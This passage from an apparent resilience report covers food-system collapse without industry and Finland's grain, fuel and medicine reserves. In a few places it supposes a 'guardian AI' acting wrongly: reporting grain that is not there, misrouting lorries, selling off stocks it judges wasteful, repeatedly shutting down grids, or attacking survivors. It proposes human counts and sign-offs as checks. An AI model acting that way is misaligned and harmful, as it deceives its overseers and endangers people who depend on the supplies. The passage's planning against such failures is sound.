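| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most on the farms that now produce the most per hectare. In later years, yields drop by almost 48% in North America and Oceania, by 44% in Europe and South America, and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use few industrial inputs, the average loss is about 26%. A separate study, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, found the same pattern.

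Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger. They had no suitable data on seeds, tools or farmers' knowledge. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that companies breed to do well for one year, and seed saved from that crop may perform badly. Farmers used to tractors would have to learn to work with animals, few of which are bred or trained for the job. They also assume that people could still distribute the remaining fuel and fertiliser. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60%.

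People directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals, so a 48% fall in yields would not necessarily mean 48% less to eat. If yields fell by 45% and people ate nearly everything that was left, they would get roughly as many calories from crops as they do now. But much of that grain would be far from the people who needed it, and in the model, global trade has largely stopped.

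Later work has looked more closely at distribution. Jehn describes a 2024 model by Blouin and colleagues that links the American food supply to electricity, fuel, transport, the internet and the workforce. Two of the researchers also worked on the crop study. The team checked the model against a week-long blackout in Venezuela, then simulated a nuclear electromagnetic pulse that removed 60% of the American grid's capacity. In the pessimistic version, the food available to Americans fell below half its normal level because food could not reach them.

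Several of these researchers work with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. Many of its best-known ideas, such as making protein from natural gas or sugar from wood, would not help here because they need working factories. For a world without industry, Moersdorf and colleagues suggest extracting protein from leaves, growing seaweed, and running tractors on gas from wood chips. They also want researchers to find out how fast people could make enough hand tools and animal-drawn ploughs. Much of this remains untested on a large scale. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new discipline to prepare for such shocks.

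### Which services set the deadline

The harm a blackout does depends on whether the power comes back before people run out of what they need. The table compares the 16 hours Spain took to restore its transmission grid with the five days the law allows in Great Britain. The survival times are rough and apply only if nobody provides a substitute.

| Service | Time until serious harm | Power back in 16 hours | Power back in five days |
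|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Minutes to hours | Some deaths | More deaths |
| Drinking water | About three days with nothing to drink | Little harm | Many deaths |
| Dialysis | A few days | Little harm for most patients | Life-threatening for many |
| Insulin | Days after a patient's own supply runs out | Little harm | About one patient in six has run out, if they collect it monthly |
| Food | Weeks for most healthy adults, but much less for babies | Little harm | Hunger, but few deaths |
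| Farm inputs | Months | None | Little harm |

How long most people can manage therefore depends on water, although in a hard winter it might depend on heating. Telephones and fuel matter more than their places in such a list suggest, because repair crews and water tankers depend on both.

Neither restoration time applies if the equipment is destroyed. Moersdorf and colleagues report that large transformers take 12–24 months to make, and that is with factories running normally. No stock of drinking water would last that long, so people would need wells or pumps that worked without the grid. Food is different, because reserves can add to a reduced harvest. If reserves would last S months on their own, and new supplies meet a share r of what people need, the reserves last

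S ÷ (1 − r) months.

The world's food reserves normally last four to seven months. A six-month reserve would last a year if harvests met half of people's food needs, and two years if they met three quarters. Keeping a service partly running can therefore help more than having a larger stock, if the food can still be transported.

### From mass death to extinction

A worldwide loss of services lasting a year or more could easily kill over 15% of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Most people live in towns and cities and could not grow their own food or find clean water nearby. But extinction would also require the deaths of the people who depend least on these services.

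The loss of services alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. About a billion people were alive in 1800, and none of them had mains electricity, artificial fertiliser or tractors. Many farmers in Africa and Asia still use few industrial inputs. Even a tenth of today's harvest would contain enough calories for about a billion people if they ate it directly. Far fewer might survive, since food would be in the wrong places and people would fight over it, but the number would have to be many thousands of times smaller before extinction became a risk.

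Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. Survivors would have advantages that people in 1800 lacked, including libraries, enormous quantities of refined metal, and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, but the plague left ploughs, mills and seed as useful as before. Modern survivors would have to rebuild industries whose parts come from dozens of countries, and the coal and oil that were easiest to reach have already been used. They would probably have many generations to do it, so recovery seems more likely than not. However, the German study covers about ten days and the crop model covers only harvests, so neither tests whether society would eventually recover.

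In the first section's invented example, a guardian that made catastrophes ten times rarer would increase the total risk of permanent loss only if more than half of the remaining catastrophes ended in permanent loss. Losing services could hardly make the share that high by itself. Most of it would have to come from the threats the guardian had been holding back, or from the guardian's own actions.

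A threat that arrived during the failure could remove what survivors were relying on. According to ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food*, a nuclear war could cut global food production by up to about 90%, because smoke would block sunlight. If the loss of industry had already cut production by 48%, and the war then cut the remainder by 90%, about 5% of the original production would be left. That could in principle feed several hundred million people, but it would be spread very unevenly. Most emergency foods that need no sunlight need factories. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how people could eat if no crops grew at all, but it assumes that infrastructure is otherwise undamaged, which would not be true after a joint failure.

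An engineered pandemic would endanger even communities with their own food and water. It would spread more slowly without air travel, and some isolated groups might escape it, but nobody could mass-produce a vaccine.

A guardian that was still running but acting wrongly could be worse than any of these. The comparisons of survival time with restoration time all assume that repairs last. If the guardian kept shutting down grids as engineers restarted them, or attacked the survivors, people's ability to farm without electricity would be much less reassuring.

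## Finland's emergency reserves and the agencies that keep them

Stored food, fuel and medicine give people time to restore a service or learn to live without it. Finland, which has 5.6 million people and a 1,340 km border with Russia, keeps nine months of grain and five months of oil and gas, according to *Finland’s strategic reserves model sets an example for Europe in crisis preparedness* (Hivert, 2026). Its governments built up these reserves for wars and trade disruptions, not the failure of an AI, but they are still a useful test of decoupling. Dry grain keeps for years without a computer, but turning it into bread for a whole country takes lorries, mills, ovens and some way to pay.

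### How the Finnish system works

The National Emergency Supply Agency runs the system, as similar bodies have done since the 1920s. A new law made it a government agency on 1 April 2026, defined its tasks more precisely and changed its funding, according to the agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026).

The state owns some stocks, including grain, and pays companies to store part of them. Fuel and medicine companies must keep stocks of their own, and other firms can agree to hold extra raw materials in return for state support.

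Most of the money comes from a fee once charged mainly on fossil fuels and now mainly on electricity. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* estimates that the fee will raise €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The revenue goes into a fund of about €2 billion, most of which is already held as stockpiled supplies. A long blackout would reduce the fee's revenue just when the agency needed money, but the fund can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission.

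The agency also plans with about 1,500 companies that it considers critical. They take part voluntarily through some thirty industry groups called pools, according to EK's *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*. The fuel and gas pools, for example, organise training and exercises and charge no fees, as the Chemical Industry Federation's *Security of supply* explains. Food manufacturers, shops, water utilities, banks and the media also have pools. If computers failed, the people who run mills and lorries might already know each other and have practised together.

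### Targets for grain, fuel and medicines

The Finnish government set the latest targets in an October 2024 decision, which guides public authorities but is not legally binding (Valtioneuvosto 2024).

| Reserve | Target in the decision | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | At least six months of average human consumption | Nine months |
| Energy | At least five months of what the country would need in a crisis | About five months of oil and gas |
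| Medicines | No number of months | A separate law has required companies to hold about three to ten months' supply, depending on the medicine |

The agency raised the grain stock from six months' supply to nine after Russia invaded Ukraine. In early 2025 it planned to return to six months to save money, and the opposition Centre Party objected in parliament, MTV Uutiset reported. The stock was still nine months in September 2026 (Lankinen, 2026, *Elinkeinoministeri Puisto*). The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health has prepared a proposal to revise the law on medicines.

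The nine-month figure assumes that people also have other food. Finns eat roughly 80 kg of grain a year, which provides about a third of their calories. If they ate only grain, the stock would last about three months. That diet would probably be safe, since the Swedish Board of Agriculture says 90–95% of people could live on grain for three months without a nutrient deficiency, according to Energy Daily.

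### Switzerland, Sweden and the European Union

Switzerland leaves nearly all its reserves with private companies. About 300 importers and manufacturers own compulsory stocks of food, fuel, fertiliser and medicines, and sell and replace the goods as part of their normal business. The government guarantees cheap bank loans for the purchases. Industry funds cover storage costs with a small levy on imports or first sales, which customers pay through higher prices. Switzerland has released fuel when low water on the Rhine held up barges, and it often releases medicines during shortages. In 2019 the government proposed to stop storing coffee because people do not need it to survive, but dropped the idea after objections.

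Sweden is rebuilding a reserve system it mostly dismantled after the Cold War. It aims to stockpile enough to give each of its 10.6 million people 3,000 calories a day for a year, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026). It is starting with four northern counties, which have little grain storage. UkrAgroConsult's *Sweden securing emergency grain stocks* reports that the 2026 budget provides 575 million kronor for grain, or about 54 kronor per person. At roughly two kronor per kilogram, that would buy about a month's food at the target rate, before storage costs. To have a year's food, Sweden will need much more money or will have to count harvests and company stocks.

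Sweden also reorganised its civil contingencies agency on 1 January 2026, giving it a clearer focus on war and renaming it the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency. In 2024 its predecessor sent every household a brochure advising people to prepare for a week on their own.

| Country | Who holds the main stocks | Who pays | Staple food | Advice to households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The state and companies | Mainly electricity users, through a fee | Nine months of grain | Three days' supplies |
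| Switzerland | Companies | Customers, through prices | Three to four months | About a week's food and three days' water |
| Sweden | The state, starting in the north | Taxpayers | Aim of a year | A week's supplies |

Swiss companies have a commercial reason to keep their stocks fresh, and the goods are already close to customers. But the companies probably manage these stocks with their ordinary business software, so a failure that stopped normal trade could also make the reserve hard to use. A separate state store is less exposed to that risk, but its staff have less practice in moving goods quickly. Finland has both kinds of reserve. Estonia stores a week's worth of prepared food for every resident, while Finland stores only ingredients, according to ERR News' *Estonia to create grain stockpile by year's end*. Prepared food takes more space and spoils sooner, but it doesn't need to be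 milled or baked.

The European Commission published the EU's first stockpiling strategy in July 2025. The strategy proposed larger shared stocks, better arrangements for moving them, lists of essential goods to show where stocks fall short, and a network for governments to compare their reserves. It did not require countries to hold fixed amounts. A week later the Commission proposed spending about €10.7 billion on civil protection and health emergencies between 2028 and 2034. Népszava's *Finnország minden válságra tartalékokat halmoz fel, az Európai Unió is tanulna tőle* reported in October 2026 that the Finnish system had become a model for the EU's preparedness plans.

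### Masks, oil and fertiliser

The COVID-19 pandemic showed the value of buying supplies before a crisis. In March 2020 Finland sent hospitals masks it had stockpiled in earlier years. With masks scarce worldwide, its emergency supply agency then tried to buy more through Finnish entrepreneurs who were not established medical suppliers. The first shipment from China included two million surgical masks, which tests found did not meet hospital standards. The agency's head resigned within days. If AI protectors and AI-run services failed together worldwide, a country might not be able to buy abroad at all.

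After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland and other members of the International Energy Agency together released about 180 million barrels of oil to calm prices, while filling stations still had fuel.

Finland also looks after some of the EU's shared stocks. In July 2026 it sent Ukraine protective equipment and other supplies worth €1.7 million, the sixth such delivery, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Suomi on toimittanut Ukrainalle materiaaliapua EU:n valmiusvarastosta* (2026). Addiyar's *9 أشهر من الحبوب و5 من الطاقة* (2026) reports that a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting energy and food supplies worldwide that summer. Finland responded to disruption in the fertiliser market with a temporary decree that lets suppliers obtain phosphorus fertiliser from more sources, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Fosforilannoitteiden saatavuutta vahvistetaan maatalouden huoltovarmuuden turvaamiseksi*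 (2026).

Officials had working telephones, banks and electricity in all these cases, so the cases don't show whether Finland could turn its grain into bread without those services.

### From the silo to the loaf

The table follows a sack of grain through a typical supply chain. Individual sites differ.

| Step | What it normally needs | Manual alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order the release | Telephones, email and digital stock records | Signed orders, couriers and a printed list of stores |
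| 2. Empty the silo | Electric conveyors and their controls | Gravity, shovels, or a conveyor that runs off a tractor |
| 3. Weigh and check the grain | Electronic scales, laboratory instruments and software | Mechanical scales, paper records, and inspection by eye and smell, which misses some toxins |
| 4. Take it to a mill | A lorry, diesel, an electric fuel pump and digital route instructions | Hand pumps and paper maps, but no good substitute for lorries and fuel |
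| 5. Mill it | A lot of electricity and automatic controls | Small engine-driven mills, hand mills, or boiling the grain whole |
| 6. Bake the bread | Water, yeast, and electric or gas ovens | Well water and wood-fired ovens, or flatbread and porridge |
| 7. Deliver it to shops | Lorries, diesel and ordering software | Fixed deliveries from a paper list, still by lorry |
| 8. Sell it | Tills, card terminals and banks' computers | Cash, written credit, ration cards or free distribution |

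People can do the software's work at every step, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Engines can replace mains electricity if there is fuel. Lorries and diesel are the hardest to do without.

Hand mills are useful for a household or village, but a national fallback needs engine-driven mills. If Finns ate only grain, they would need about 3,500 tonnes a day, or some 90 lorryloads. A person with a hand mill might grind 40 kg in an eight-hour day, so Finland would need almost 90,000 people milling. About 350 small engine-driven mills could do the same work if each ground ten tonnes a day.

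The Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto) acknowledges many of these dependencies. In its decision, it says the financial sector relies heavily on constant electricity, telecommunications and services elsewhere in Europe, and that Finland must have domestic backups for critical payments. It also calls for alternative ways to distribute food in a serious disruption. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, the agency and grocery companies are testing ways to keep shops and fuel deliveries going in the Kymenlaakso region in 2026. A related project is intended to keep fuel available by using emergency generators.

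The supply chain is becoming more digital. According to the agency's review, society depends increasingly on AI and automated systems, which makes it more efficient but also more vulnerable. A survey of 140 critical companies found that their ability to handle cyber threats had not improved since 2022. The National Emergency Supply Agency had already reported in 2024 that such companies were relying more on cloud services.

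The Finnish reserves are largely independent of AI while in storage, but much less so once people need to use them. If an AI that managed deliveries stopped, staff could switch to paper lists, provided they had printed them beforehand. The locations of the stores are secret, according to *Så länge räcker beredskapslagren* (Eriksson, 2026). That helps protect them from attack, but it also means that few people could find them from memory, so the agency would need to keep sealed paper lists of the locations in several places.

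An AI that acted wrongly could do more damage before anyone noticed. It might report grain that was not there, send lorries to the wrong towns, or gradually sell off stocks it judged wasteful. Regular counts by people who visit the silos would reveal missing grain. Requiring a person to sign for every large release would protect the remaining grain, as long as that person had information that did not come from the AI.

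### Months of supply and months of repair

The next table compares how long Finland's reserves would last with how long repairs would take, assuming that nothing new arrives and that people use the stocks at a steady rate.

| Repair time | Grain alongside other food (nine months) | Grain as the only food (three months) | Energy (five months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Enough | Enough | Enough |
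| Four months | Enough | One month short | Enough |
| Eight months | Enough | Five months short | Three months short |
| 18 months | Nine months short | 15 months short | 13 months short |

If repairs took eight months, the country could run out of diesel while it still had grain in its silos. But moving and milling grain takes little fuel. Suppose each of the 90 daily loads needs two round trips of 400 km, one to a mill and one to the shops. At 40 litres per 100 km, the lorries would burn about 29,000 litres a day. Generators for the mills might need another 75,000. The total is less than 2% of Finland's normal diesel use. Officials could therefore keep the grain moving for far longer than five months if they set aside a small part of the fuel at the start and could stop other users from taking it.

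Repairs could take 18 months if large transformers are destroyed, longer than any reserve in the table would last. The stocks would then have to keep people alive until the next harvest, which is why Finland also stores seed. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland’s Security of Supply* (2026) concludes that in a long crisis a society needs quick repairs, dispersed facilities and enough people to run them, as well as stockpiles and backups.

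Reserves also have to reach people soon enough. Suppose the first bread from the state's grain arrives ten days after a failure, and the shops can supply food for three days. (Both figures are invented.) Households with three days of food at home would go without for four days, while those with a week's food would have no gap. Finland's advice to households covers 72 hours and concentrates on water, food and reliable information, according to *In Finland, emergency preparedness starts with three essentials* (Lahti, 2026). Of these, water is the most urgent. Household supplies are also the reserve least dependent on AI, since nobody has to deliver them. But people with little money or storage space may not have any.

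### Cost, spoilage and national cover

Finland's emergency stockpiling cost €40 million in 2025. That is about €7 per resident, or €4.53 by the agency's figure, which excludes the cost of the capital tied up in the stocks. This is a small expense compared with even one day of hunger, though critics of large reserves can point out that the money is wasted if no crisis comes. Governments still consider cutting reserves for small savings, as the plan to reduce the grain stock showed.

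Finnish grain stores limit spoilage by using the oldest grain first and replacing it with new, according to Raivaaja's *Finland is ready for the next crisis*. This rotation depends on trade and on contracts with the companies that store the grain. Koskiahde (2026), in *Varmuusvarastojen ylläpitäjiltä ei vaadita viljan kotimaisuutta*, reports that these companies do not have to hold Finnish grain, and a representative of the farmers' union wants the contracts updated. Only about 2% of the enlarged stock is imported. Imported grain feeds people just as well, but buying from Finnish farmers helps keep them in business for the next harvest. Valtioneuvosto considers it unrealistic to stockpile enough finished food to feed the country, because of the volume and the limited shelf life, so the plan depends on food factories staying open.

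A more serious objection is that Finland's reserves protect fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people. A guardian AI's failure could affect every country at once, and most have no comparable system. Rich countries that rush to stockpile during a shortage can also raise prices for poor ones. Buying gradually in good years avoids most of that harm, and shared stocks such as the EU's can help other countries. The world may already have enough grain in storage. Supplying everyone for nine months at the Finnish rate would take roughly 500 million tonnes, and world stocks are usually above 800 million. But about half of those stocks are in China, and moving them would take ships, ports and agreement between governments.

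Several crises can also draw on the same reserve. In *Climate risks could multiply disruptions to Finland’s security of supply*, Väätäinen (2026) warns that climate change makes simultaneous crises more likely. Grain that people ate after a failed harvest would not be available if an AI failed the following spring.

### Neglect in quiet years

Sweden's experience shows how quickly a country can lose its reserves when danger seems remote. Finland kept its stocks after the Cold War with help from a fee outside the normal budget. But the fee raised less money as people used less fossil fuel, so the agency ran persistent deficits and gave up measures it considered important. Moving the fee to electricity should solve that problem for now.

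A guardian AI that worked well for decades could make grain reserves seem as unnecessary as manual controls. The AI might correctly advise that the chance of needing the grain in any one year was tiny. Parliament could make the reserves harder to neglect by setting minimum stocks in law, since the present targets are only guidance, and by having independent inspectors count the stocks and publish the totals. It could also require the agency to turn some of the grain into bread each year without the AI. The bread could go to schools, so little food would be wasted and people would see what the reserve was for.
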